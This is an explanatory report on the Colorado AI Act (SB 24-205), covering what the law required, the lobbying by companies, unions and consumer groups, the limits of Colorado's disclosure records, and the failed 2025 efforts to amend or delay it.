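# Lobbying over the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), 2024–2025

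## What the law required and why the governor signed it with reservations

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was a state law against discrimination by artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, making Colorado the first U.S. state with a broad law on such systems. Its requirements were due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but never did. Companies, trade associations, unions and consumer groups kept lobbying over the text. The legislature postponed the start date in August 2025, and Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

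### Which decisions and which companies it covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people on grounds such as age, race, sex, disability, religion or limited proficiency in English. The definition excluded a company's use of a system only to test it for bias, or only to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

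A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident got a covered service or opportunity, or on its cost or terms. The law covered education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Because the definition included cost and terms, a lender that approved everyone but charged some borrowers more was also making consequential decisions.

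An AI system counted as high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. Its output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. Under this low threshold, software that only ranked candidates for a human recruiter could qualify. Spreadsheets, spam filters, calculators and a dozen or so other everyday technologies did not count as high-risk unless someone used them as a substantial factor in such a decision.

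The law imposed duties on developers, the businesses that built or substantially modified AI systems, and on deployers, the businesses that used high-risk systems. Insurers already subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks and credit unions whose regulators examined them under equivalent standards.

### Who owed what to whom

Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees bought software to score job applications. Under the law, the software vendor was the developer and the company was the deployer. Both had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. In an enforcement case, a court would presume that either one had used reasonable care if it had carried out the law's specific duties, but the attorney general could rebut that presumption.

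The vendor owed most of its duties to its customer. It had to summarize for the customer the kinds of data used in training, describe the software's limits and known harmful uses, explain how it had tested for bias, and provide whatever else the customer needed to make its own assessment of the software. It also had to post a statement on its website about the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed the risks. If its own testing showed that the software had probably caused discrimination, or a customer credibly reported that it had, the vendor had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer.

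The company needed a risk management program, which the law measured against published standards such as the AI framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also had to complete an impact assessment of the software and repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the software's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks, and the steps taken against those risks. If the company found that the software had discriminated, it too had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

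The law required a company to tell an applicant, before making a decision, that AI would play a part in it, and to describe the system in plain language. If the company then turned the applicant down, it had to give the main reasons, including how and how much the system had contributed, and the type and source of the data it had used. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible.

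The same company could have skipped the risk program, the impact assessment and its own website statement if it had fewer than 50 employees, did not train the software on its own data, used it as the vendor intended, and passed on the vendor's impact assessment. It would still have had to give applicants the notices and the appeal. The law did not require anyone to disclose trade secrets.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A violation was a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection statute, with civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A business had a defense if it found and fixed the problem itself and followed a recognized risk management framework. A rejected applicant could not sue under the act but kept any claims available under existing civil rights law.

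### Four weeks in the legislature

Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, introduced the bill on April 10, 2024. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it 3–2 on April 24, and the full Senate passed it 23–11 on May 3. On May 8, the last day of the session, the House passed an amended version 41–22, and the Senate repassed the amended bill 28–7. All nine sponsors were Democrats.

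Rodriguez had followed a bill in Connecticut, and the plan was for the two states to act together. But according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, a veto threat effectively killed the Connecticut bill the day before Colorado's final vote. That left Colorado to act first and alone, which gave the bill's critics one of their better arguments.

### What each side asked for

The most useful industry document from that month is a letter of April 24 from BSA (2024), the trade association for business software makers, whose members include Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Workday. It is not a letter of opposition. BSA praised the focus on high-risk uses, the impact assessments, the split between developers and deployers, and the absence of any right for individuals to sue. Its requests were narrower:

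- limit consequential decisions to eligibility, so that differences in cost or terms would not count;
- drop the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general;
- drop the developer's duty to explain how a person should monitor the system in use;
- strike a section on general-purpose AI models, the kind that can serve many different tasks;
- write clear duties into the statute, so that the attorney general would not need a broad rulemaking.

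Lawmakers struck the section on general-purpose models, but BSA got little on its other points. The enacted text kept the phrase "cost or terms", the reports to the attorney general and the monitoring instructions. It also let the attorney general write rules on most of the main duties.

Other business groups were much less supportive. The Consumer Technology Association, in a letter in the same committee packet, opposed the bill outright and called "reasonable care" too vague a standard for such a fast-changing technology. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association, a separate group with more than 300 member companies, told Polis the process had been "rushed". The association objected in particular to the right of appeal, arguing that applicants could appeal any decision they disliked because they cannot know whether an algorithm discriminated against them.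 Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, asked for a veto. It warned that the disclosures could expose business strategies, and it preferred stronger civil rights law to a statute about AI alone.

After the signing, the Software & Information Industry Association listed the complaints that would recur for the next two years. Its *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed* objected to the burden on small and medium-sized firms and the lack of meaningful outside input. It also questioned whether the requirements would work in practice and whether the state had the means to oversee them.

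Consumer and worker advocates thought the bill too weak. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, told the Judiciary Committee in April 24 testimony that a company could avoid the bill's requirements by declaring that its software was not a substantial factor in a decision. Nobody could contradict the company, since applicants often do not know that AI is involved. CDT asked for a wider definition, reasons for adverse decisions, independent auditors for the impact assessments, and a right for individuals to sue. It also asked lawmakers to remove the presumptions and defenses that favored companies.

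CDT got more of what it wanted than its tone at the time suggested. The enacted law defined "substantial factor" by whether the output could alter the outcome, much as CDT had proposed, and added a requirement to explain rejections. The rule on how to deliver notices (directly, in plain language, in the languages the business normally uses, in a format accessible to people with disabilities) matches CDT's suggested wording almost exactly. These similarities don't prove that CDT influenced the law, because CDT and BSA both pointed lawmakers to the Connecticut text, and some of the changes may have come from there. CDT got none of the changes it sought on auditors, private lawsuits and company defenses.

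Industry and consumer advocates did not split neatly over the bill. CDT pointed out in testimony that key sections matched, almost verbatim, model legislation from Workday, which sells human resources software. Workday told The Colorado Sun that it had not engaged with Colorado lawmakers, but it congratulated Polis on the result. CDT's Matt Scherer called the law "as good as I could hope for" given those origins.

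The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, testified against the bill at the House committee hearing on May 4, on the same panel as the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses. One supported the bill, four opposed it, one was neutral and eleven wanted amendments, including the state's bankers, its hospitals and the ACLU of Colorado.

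### The signing letter

Polis had made money in internet businesses before he entered politics, and people at the Capitol talked about a possible veto. He signed the bill but told legislators in a letter that he did so "with reservations".

The governor complained that the law created a "complex compliance regime" for all developers and deployers doing business in Colorado, with only narrow exceptions, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. That description is fair for the vendor and the employer in the example above, since each had to produce documents and keep them current whether or not anyone had suffered harm.

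Polis also objected to liability without intent. He wrote that discrimination laws normally prohibit discriminatory conduct, whereas this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2024), and he urged legislators to revisit the point. The objection is weaker than it sounds. Federal employment law has covered some unintended discrimination since 1971, when the Supreme Court held that a neutral hiring test with a lopsided effect could be illegal, and the Colorado act's definition covered only treatment or impact that was already "unlawful". A deployer was also not automatically liable if its software discriminated by accident, because its duty was to use reasonable care. The act's new obligation was to look for such effects and report them.

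Polis wrote that a patchwork of state laws could "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market". He therefore thought that protecting consumers from AI discrimination was "better considered and applied by the federal government", which could override differing state rules and apply the same rules to companies nationwide. Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law* quotes the passage at length. Congress was not close to passing such a law, so his preference gave Colorado legislators little to act on. Polis hoped that signing the bill would at least further the national conversation.

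Polis thanked the sponsors and encouraged them to "significantly improve on this before it takes effect", The Hill reported. He also asked industry to use the time to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He had already told reporters that the late start date left ample time for improvements, and a companion bill, HB 24-1468, had enlarged a legislative task force to study AI and bias.

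### The June letter

Before the end of May, a group of trade associations responded to Polis's invitation with a joint letter, citing his signing statement and asking him to work with legislators on their objections (American Financial Services Association [AFSA], 2024).

On June 13 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez answered with a public letter that was far more specific than the signing letter. They promised to narrow the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones, and to aim the rules at developers rather than smaller companies that only use AI inside software they have bought. They would replace up-front disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact, and the consumer's right of appeal with a right to complain to the attorney general. They also promised to keep Colorado in line with other states, and said they were open to delaying the law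 to do so.

These changes would have removed much of what the law had added for the job applicant. The applicant would have had to complain to a state office instead of getting human review from the employer, and might have received no advance notice. The promises were not binding, since only the legislature could amend the statute, and the bill's two lead sponsors in the House, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, had not signed. But the governor, the senator who wrote the law and the official who would enforce it had all signed, so business groups could reasonably treat the list as an opening offer.

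### Why nobody could stop lobbying

Polis's letter and a start date 20 months away kept the argument over the law in the legislature. After an ordinary signature, most of it would have moved to compliance departments and the attorney general's rulemaking. The governor had told companies that the text would change, so money spent on lobbyists might save them much more in compliance costs. Consumer and labor groups could lose what they had just won, but a reopened bill was also their only chance to get the private lawsuits and audits they had been refused. Even companies content with the law had reason to follow the debate, because an amendment to help small deployers could shift duties onto developers.

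If legislators did nothing, every duty would begin on February 1, 2026, which favored the law's defenders. MultiState counted two legislative sessions in which to make changes, but Colorado's regular session opens in January, so the 2026 session would leave only a few weeks. In practice, anyone seeking relief had one full session, in 2025, to get it unless they could delay the start date.

The dispute over the law continued in two later bills. The Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), or SB 25-318, would have amended the law in the regular session, but a Senate committee killed it on May 5. SB25B-004, from the special session that August, was introduced as a rewrite, but the final version delayed the law's effective date to June 30, 2026.

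## Who lobbied and what the disclosures show about money

Colorado's lobbying disclosures show clearly who worked on the AI law but are a poor guide to what they paid, because lobbyists report their income by client and their positions by bill, and no form connects the two. Any dollar total for lobbying on SB 24-205 is therefore an estimate or includes money that also paid for work on other bills.

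### How the disclosure system works

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Sunshine Law* defines a professional lobbyist as someone a client pays to influence bills, vetoes, state rules and a few related matters. The lobbyist must register with the Secretary of State before starting work. After any month with lobbying income or expenses, the lobbyist must file a statement by the 15th of the next month. Lobbying firms file too. Clients do not have to report, according to the Secretary of State's guidance, so the public learns about a company's payments from the lobbyists and firms it paid.

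A monthly statement contains:

- the name of each client that paid $100 or more, and the amount;
- the number of each bill the lobbyist worked on, and whether the client was supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring it;
- the lobbyist's expenses, including gifts to officials and payments for advertising.

During a session, lobbyists also have 72 hours to report a new bill or a new position. This rule mattered for SB 25-318, which lasted only from April 28 to May 5, 2025, because the monthly statements for April were not due until May 15.

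A client organization does not have to name its shareholders, investors, coalition partners, members or donors, and a trade association's lobbyist does not have to report the dues the association collects for lobbying. TechNet, a technology trade association, therefore appears in the filings as a single client, regardless of which companies pay for its work.

People who are not registered lobbyists can testify or give information to a committee without filing anything, provided they do nothing more and say whom they represent. That may be why BSA and the Center for Democracy & Technology have no entries on SB 24-205 in the disclosures, despite their requests to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Workday has none either, which is consistent with its statement that it had not engaged with the state's lawmakers.

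Trying to persuade the governor to call a special session, or to put a topic on its agenda, counts as lobbying. Lobbyists who did this in the summer of 2025 had to report it, but a search for SB25B-004 would miss those reports because there was no bill number yet.

### Counting clients

FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, copies the state's position filings onto a page for each bill. On its page for the Colorado General Assembly's SB 25-318, IBM is one client but fills eight rows: one for the lobbying firm HB Strategies, one for each of six HB Strategies staff, and one for a second firm, J. Andrew Green & Associates. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Client Lobbyist Directory* (2025) also lists a firm and its employees separately under each client.

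The same eight lobbyists registered for 12 other clients on SB 25-318, including two rural counties, the county sheriffs and an association of theater owners. They account for 104 of the roughly 290 distinct rows. Each of them appears in 13 rows, so the number of rows overstates the number of lobbyists.

The page also repeats its last rows several times, and some clients appear under more than one name. Google, for example, is listed as both "Google LLC" and "Google LLC and its Affiliates" on the 2024 bill. The table below merges these names, leaves out state agencies (which do not report positions) and uses each client's latest position. A client counts as divided if its filings ended with more than one position.

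| Bill | Clients | Supporting | Amending | Monitoring | Opposing | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205 (2024) | 86 | 1 | 40 | 30 | 9 | 6 |
| SB 25-318 (spring 2025) | 93 | 1 | 44 | 39 | 6 | 3 |
| SB25B-004 (August 2025, early filings only) | 24 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

These totals can change by a few depending on how clients are counted. The count for SB 25-318, for example, treats UnitedHealth and its subsidiary Optum as two clients. The row for SB25B-004 comes from a copy made around the opening of the special session, so it is far from complete, and its low total is not evidence that interest had fallen.

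### Who took which position

Consumer Reports was the only client registered in support of SB 24-205, but the bill still passed both chambers comfortably in 2024. In this case, the tally of registered positions was a poor guide to how legislators would vote.

Google, Microsoft and Salesforce registered their positions as "amending". Amazon and Meta each had some lobbyists listed as "amending" and others as "monitoring". The nine opponents were the Consumer Technology Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, five local business groups and a rail union. Verizon was opposed until May 1, but no individual company was still opposed at the end. The U.S. Chamber registered on May 7, the day before the final votes, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association registered on May 24, a week after Polis signed the bill. Neither OpenAI nor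 Anthropic appears in the filings on this bill or on SB 25-318.

Labor groups initially opposed the bill but later softened their registered positions. The Colorado AFL-CIO registered as opposing on April 12, then changed to amending on May 4 and to monitoring on May 6. AFT Colorado, a teachers' union, went from opposing to amending on May 6, and Teamsters Local 455 went from opposing to monitoring on May 8. These labels can lag behind a group's actual position or simplify it. The AFL-CIO, for example, changed to amending on the same day it testified against the bill in the House.

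Several insurance clients, including Cigna, State Farm and the American Council of Life Insurers, changed their listed position from "amending" to "monitoring" between May 5 and May 7. The filings do not include reasons, but the clients may have stopped asking for changes because the bill's special provision for insurers gave them what they needed.

On SB 25-318, the 2025 bill to amend the law, the only registered supporter was Cigna. Google, Amazon, Salesforce and TechNet sought amendments, while Consumer Reports and the AFL-CIO monitored. The six opponents were an odd group:

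- the Colorado Technology Association;
- Colorado Concern, a group of business leaders;
- the Colorado Women's Chamber of Commerce;
- T-Mobile;
- the Colorado Association of Chiefs of Police;
- the Colorado Plaintiff Employment Lawyers Association, whose members represent workers against employers.

The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed the 2024 bill and sought amendments in 2025, while the Colorado Technology Association sought amendments in 2024 and opposed the 2025 bill. A group's listed position could change without its views necessarily changing. The 2024 bill created the duties and the 2025 bill would have revised them, so a group could dislike both for the same reason.

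FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) lists four supporters in the early filings on the special-session bill, SB25B-004: the ACLU of Colorado, the AFL-CIO, and a Latina reproductive rights organization and its action fund. Microsoft, TechNet, the Colorado Technology Association and the American Innovators Network were among those seeking amendments. These positions applied to the bill as introduced, when it would have rewritten the law. The bill was later changed to delay the law instead, and these filings do not show that the ACLU or the AFL-CIO supported the delay.

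### What "amending" leaves out

Nearly half the clients on each of the two regular-session bills registered as "amending", which means only that they wanted some change to the text. The form does not record which change they wanted, how large it was, or whether they would accept the bill without it.

In 2024 the label covered both Google and the ACLU of Colorado. On SB 25-318 it covered Google, the state's hospitals, rural schools, landlords and county sheriffs. The filings don't show whether a client wanted, for example, a narrower definition, a blanket exemption or stronger rights for consumers.

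A "monitoring" registration can also mislead. BSA registered as monitoring SB 25-318 from May 1, 2025, but in December 2024 it had given the Colorado General Assembly a marked-up copy of the whole AI Act. "Opposing" is just as ambiguous, since a technology trade group and lawyers who sue employers are unlikely to have wanted the same replacement for SB 25-318. Finding out what a client wanted requires reading its letters and testimony.

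### The two startup coalitions

Two clients whose names suggested small technology companies sought amendments. The Colorado Independent AI Coalition registered on SB 25-318 at the end of April 2025 through two firms, JLH Consulting & Public Affairs and Political Advocacy. The American Innovators Network registered on SB25B-004 on August 21 through August Policy Strategies.

congress.wiki's *American Innovators Network* describes the network as a New York nonprofit representing small technology startups and entrepreneurs, which also lobbied Congress on federal legislation to override state AI rules. That description covers the companies it speaks for, but not who funds it. The position filings name no backers for either coalition, and Colorado law did not require any. They therefore cannot show whether startups themselves, larger technology companies or investors paid for the lobbying.

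This matters because legislators tend to be more sympathetic to small companies than to large ones. Colorado prohibits lobbyists from hiding a client's identity from officials, but they can comply by naming the coalition.

### The "150 lobbyists"

Axios Denver counted more than 100 organizations and roughly 150 lobbyists working on SB25B-004. The count covered organizations on every side, including the unions and civil liberties groups that supported the bill as introduced, so some retellings are wrong to say that the technology industry hired all 150 lobbyists.

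Fewer than half of the 24 clients in the early filings were technology, telecommunications or payments interests, even with those categories defined broadly. The rest included United Airlines, mortgage lenders, behavioral health providers and the associations that represent Colorado's cities and counties.

The 47 rows in the early filings contain 30 different names, belonging to 22 people and eight firms. One of those people, Dieter Raemdonck, represented a health insurance association, a mortgage lenders' association, a financial company and an airline. A figure of 150 lobbyists therefore does not mean that 150 people worked full time on the bill.

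### Why the money does not add up to a total

Colorado's lobbying statute requires lobbyists to report how much each client paid them. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Lobbyist Regulation* (2019) repeats that requirement for the monthly statements, and an annual statement gives each client's total for the fiscal year, which runs from July to June. Lobbyists report bills and positions separately from payments. They must divide money between lobbying and other work, so an in-house lobbyist with other duties reports only the lobbying portion, but they do not have to divide that portion among bills.

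The state's public data also don't break down lobbying income and expenses by bill. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Information Marketplace* has one file that links lobbyists, clients, bills and positions, but income and expenses are in separate files, organized by lobbyist and month.

Suppose a software company pays a Denver firm $6,000 for its work in May, and the firm works on the AI bill and five others. The firm reports $6,000 from the company and, separately, a position on each of the six bills. Someone researching the AI bill might attribute the whole fee to it, but doing the same for all six bills would count the $6,000 payment as $36,000. Splitting the fee evenly gives $1,000 per bill, but that is a guess, because the firm may have spent most of its time on the AI bill or almost none.

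Subcontracting can also inflate the total. If the firm pays a second lobbyist $2,000 of the fee, that lobbyist reports the $2,000 as income too, and adding the reported amounts gives $8,000. The 2024 filings appear to include such an arrangement, listing Trimpa Group, a lobbying firm, as the client of another firm, Legacy Consulting Colorado.

### Dollar figures for named clients

The expense data from the Colorado Secretary of State (2025) have no column for clients or bills, but some entries name a company in the description. The table shows these entries for two companies that registered on SB 24-205, with amounts rounded to the nearest dollar.

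| Company named | Period | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January–May 2024 | $25,653 | Staff time reported by one lobbyist, Ron Barnes |
| Google | October 2024 | $1,300 | Staff time reported by Barnes |
| DoorDash | January–May 2024 | $19,962 | Staff time and expenses reported by one lobbyist, Jordan Bailey |

None of this money can be attributed to the AI law. The entries cover the lobbyists' work in general, and neither Barnes nor Bailey registered a position on SB 24-205. Google's four entries on that bill belong to other lobbyists, including the outside firm RXN Group, whose fees are not part of these amounts. Barnes reported about two-thirds of the January–May total for January through March, before the bill was introduced.

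The DoorDash figures suggest even more strongly that the money was for other business. Bailey reported only $1,507 of the $19,962 for April and May, when the legislature considered the bill. Bailey also reported $38,088 in January and February for a "Colorado Lobby Day", again before the AI bill existed. DoorDash registered on SB 24-205 through a different team, and only as monitoring the bill.

Ruthie Barko, who later registered as a lobbyist for TechNet on SB 25-318, reported spending $150 on advertising, printing and literature in February 2025, two months before that bill was introduced. The expense data are from April 29, 2025, the day after the bill's introduction, so they include almost no spending from the dispute over it and none from the special session. The American Innovators Network's most recent federal report lists no lobbying expenditures, according to congress.wiki, but that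 report covers lobbying of Congress and doesn't show what the network spent in Colorado.

### Advertising and other spending

Professional lobbyists must report payments to media outlets for advertisements related to their lobbying, including those placed by their employer or agent. Some reports name the bill, such as the American Tort Reform Association's report of $1,600 for Facebook advertising in February 2020 with the purpose "oppose S.B. 93". Others omit it, including a March 2025 report by a lobbyist at Plus Communications of $1,090 for digital advertising, which names neither a client nor a bill and so doesn't show whether the advertising concerned AI.

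Other spending may not appear in the filings. The statute defines lobbying as communicating with officials or urging others to do so. A campaign arguing that AI rules hurt startups would probably fall outside that definition if it didn't ask anyone to contact a legislator or the governor, as would a policy paper written for general readers. The statute also exempts routine publications that an organization sends mainly to its members, and volunteer lobbyists do not file statements.

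## The failed attempt to amend the law in spring 2025

Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised in June 2024 to revise the Colorado AI Act. A legislative task force discussed possible changes that autumn and winter but produced no draft. Rodriguez introduced his own bill, SB 25-318, on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. A week later he asked a Senate committee to kill it.

### What the task force could not settle

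The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists 26 members, four of them legislators. Rodriguez was chair and Titone vice chair. The business members included Ruthie Barko of TechNet, Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association and Seth Sternberg, who ran the technology firm Honor. Other members included Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, Matt Scherer of CDT, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports and a law professor from the University of Colorado.

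Over six meetings, 13 companies and business groups gave presentations, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce. Four organizations spoke on the public-interest panels.

The report, published in February 2025, sorted the proposed changes by how close the two sides were to agreeing. They apparently agreed on "a handful of relatively minor" ones, which the report does not name. The task force thought that with more time the two sides could also agree on which decisions counted as consequential, which technologies to exempt, what documents developers owed their customers and when impact assessments were due. Other changes depended on each other. For example, their willingness to change what companies had to tell the attorney general might depend on what companies had to tell consumers directly.

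They were deadlocked on much of the rest:

- **Duty of care.** Members could not agree on whether to keep the duty to use reasonable care against discrimination, or to replace it with something stricter or looser.
- **Small businesses.** According to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*, some members wanted to extend the law's small-business exemption to developers, while others warned that this would weaken accountability. Titone argued that a company's impact mattered more than its size, since a small startup can affect millions of people.
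- **Trade secrets and disclosure.** Business members feared that explaining how their systems worked would help competitors and foreign adversaries. Public-interest members replied that they wanted only enough information to check that a company was obeying the law.
- **Scope, appeals and enforcement.** The sides also disagreed about the meaning of "substantial factor", the right to appeal, the attorney general's power to write rules, and whether companies should get time to fix violations before the state acted.

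### What SB 25-318 would have changed

The table compares the 2024 law with SB 25-318 as introduced (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2025).

| Subject | 2024 law | SB 25-318 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Unlawful differential treatment or impact on listed grounds | A violation of existing anti-discrimination law |
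| Duty of reasonable care | Developers and deployers | Neither |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Risk programs and impact assessments | Any system that was a substantial factor in a decision | Only systems that decided without meaningful human involvement |
| Exemption for small deployers | Fewer than 50 employees | Fewer than 500 from 2027, falling in steps to fewer than 100 from April 2029 |
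| Appeals | Most adverse decisions | Only decisions based on wrong personal data or unlawful information, with further exceptions |
| Time to fix a violation and keep a legal defense | No fixed limit | Seven days |
| Start date | February 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027, for most duties; May 1, 2026, for notices about decisions |

Developers would have gained the most. They would have lost the duty of care and the duty to report discrimination, which BSA had asked lawmakers to drop in 2024. A developer could also have avoided the law almost entirely by releasing its model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) under an open license. From 2027, a company selling a general-purpose model could have done the same by not promoting it for consequential decisions or by barring customers by contract from using it for them. A customer that used the model for such decisions anyway would have been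 liable, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318* (2025). Young companies with little revenue or investment would have had fewer documents to produce until 2030 if their systems made only a few thousand decisions a year.

The proposed definition of algorithmic discrimination would have helped companies by tying the law to statutes they already had to follow. But it would not have addressed Polis's objection to liability without intent, because some of those statutes already covered unintended discrimination.

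Deployers had a more mixed result. An exemption for hiring would have freed the 200-employee Denver company with the applicant-scoring software from all the deployer duties, including the notices to applicants, until the end of March 2030. To qualify, the company would have had to use the software as intended and let applicants see the vendor's impact assessment. From April 2030, the exemption would have covered only companies with fewer than 15 employees.

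The bill would have required lenders and landlords without an exemption to tell people much more than the 2024 law did. Their notices would have had to name the system and its developer, describe the personal traits the system evaluated and how it evaluated them, and explain what part humans played in the decision. Lenders and landlords that could not give accurate notices would have been barred from using the system. Their impact assessments would also have had to cover risks to accessibility, privacy and labor rights. The notices would have been due from May 2026, but the attorney general could not have enforced any part of the law until January 2027.

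Consumers would have gained from the fuller notices but lost the right to appeal in most cases. A rejected applicant could not have appealed once someone else had taken the only opening, even if the software had used wrong data. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan quotes Scherer in *A view from DC* as saying that industry "got nearly all of the changes it wanted". Scherer added that the law's foundation was still strong and that "this might be the best we can get right now".

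Business groups disagreed. TechNet still considered "substantial factor" too vague and wanted it to cover only decisions without human review, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. SB 25-318 partly met this demand by applying that test to impact assessments but not to notices. TechNet also wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and objected to the seven-day limit. It had a good case on the limit, because the defense in SB 25-318 also required that the violation was inadvertent, involved no negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 consumers.

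### The hearing on May 5

Rodriguez opened the hearing by handing out amendment L.017, a "strike below" amendment, which replaces a bill's whole text. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) does not describe the amendment's contents. Capitol reporters understood that Rodriguez planned to drop his revisions and only postpone the 2024 law by about ten weeks. The Colorado Sun gave the new date as April 14, 2026, while The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025) gave April 1. April 14 is more likely to be correct, since Titone proposed that date in the House the next day.

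Nine people testified, none in favor. Five opposed the bill, four for the Colorado Technology Association and one for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, although the chamber's registered position was "amending". TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association asked for amendments. Forseth, speaking for the AFL-CIO, was neutral.

Morris Saunders told the committee that Colorado was still the only state with such a law, and asked for a delay to the end of 2026. Rodriguez asked whether the bill was at least an improvement. According to The Colorado Sun, she answered that if her board had thought so, the association would have sought amendments instead of opposing the bill.

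Jenifer Waller of the bankers' association objected to how SB 25-318 treated anti-fraud software. The bill exempted the software except when it made a consequential decision, which Waller said would include blocking a card payment. Banks would then have to notify a customer every time they stopped a suspicious transaction. Her reading was plausible because the bill counted banking transactions as consequential and the denial of a service as adverse. Another clause protected companies' ability to prevent fraud, but it did not clearly excuse them from sending notices.

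Forseth said labor and consumer groups had given industry "90% of what they wanted". She thought this was not enough because technology companies could not agree among themselves on how the state should regulate them.

The attorney general, who would have enforced the law, also disliked the bill. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, called it "inadequate" and asked for a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it in time. He thought deployers should perhaps disclose their use of AI, but that developers should do the impact assessments. He wrote that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

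Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican member of the task force, then moved amendment L.014. It would have delayed the law until January 1, 2027, according to The Sum & Substance. The committee rejected it 3–4, with the three Republicans in favor and the four Democrats, including Rodriguez, against. Rodriguez never moved his own amendment. Less than a minute after the vote on L.014, he moved to postpone SB 25-318 indefinitely, and the committee agreed 5–2, with Republican Larry Liston joining the Democrats.

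### The letter and the midnight attempt

The decision seems to have surprised Polis, who told The Colorado Sun that afternoon that he had no update on the bill. Within hours he sent legislators a letter asking them to delay the law until January 2027. Weiser, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, U.S. Senator Michael Bennet and U.S. Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed it. All six were Democrats, and Bennet and Weiser were competing to succeed Polis as governor. The signers argued that a pause would let consumer advocates, businesses and other states work out a "balanced, future-ready framework".

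It was too late for a new bill, so supporters of a delay chose one already under way, SB 25-322, whose title the Senate had narrowed to discovery requests in the attorney general's consumer protection lawsuits. On the night of May 6, Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, moved to widen the title and add the delay. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2025) changed the act's starting date from February 1, 2026, to January 1, 2027. Lindstedt told the House that school districts, businesses and universities had asked legislators to get the law right, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025).

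The House had to give the bill preliminary approval by midnight to leave time for a final vote on the session's last day. *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (Colorado Politics, 2025) reports that Majority Leader Monica Duran limited debate to an hour. Titone's alternative, a delay to April 14, failed, and the amended bill passed on a voice vote after 11:30 p.m. Duran tried to block further amendments at the one remaining procedural step but lost 30–34, and Titone then talked through a series of them until 11:59. The House put off its remaining business to avoid running into the session's last day, and SB 25-322 died, along with its proposed delay of the law.

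IBM, Motorola and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition registered on SB 25-322 in the hours before the debate, according to Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025). The timing suggests that they knew the delay was coming, but does not show who proposed it. IBM and Motorola may have had another reason to register, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025) also describes an exemption from the state's right-to-repair law for some information technology equipment.

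### Why the attempt failed

Business groups blamed the timing. Sternberg called SB 25-318 "a last minute, poorly executed patch", and a week was little time to check 36 pages of amendments to a complicated statute. The late start also explains why nobody could revive the bill after May 5. But it does not explain the disagreement, because TechNet's main complaints in May concerned "substantial factor", trade secrets and the time to fix violations, all of which the task force had listed as deadlocked in February. Rodriguez told the committee that he had seen a couple of weeks earlier that there was no consensus, but had introduced the bill anyway, hoping for a breakthrough.

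Titone thought companies only wanted more time and would use it to seek repeal. Some evidence suggests that they did want more time. The Colorado Technology Association asked for a delay at the hearing, and on May 19 the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Polis for a special session to postpone the law until 2027. But SB 25-318 as introduced would have postponed most duties until January 2027, and the Colorado Technology Association still opposed it. Its members must have disliked the bill's other provisions as well, or expected to get the delay without them. If they expected that, they misjudged Rodriguez, whose decision left the original law and its date in place.

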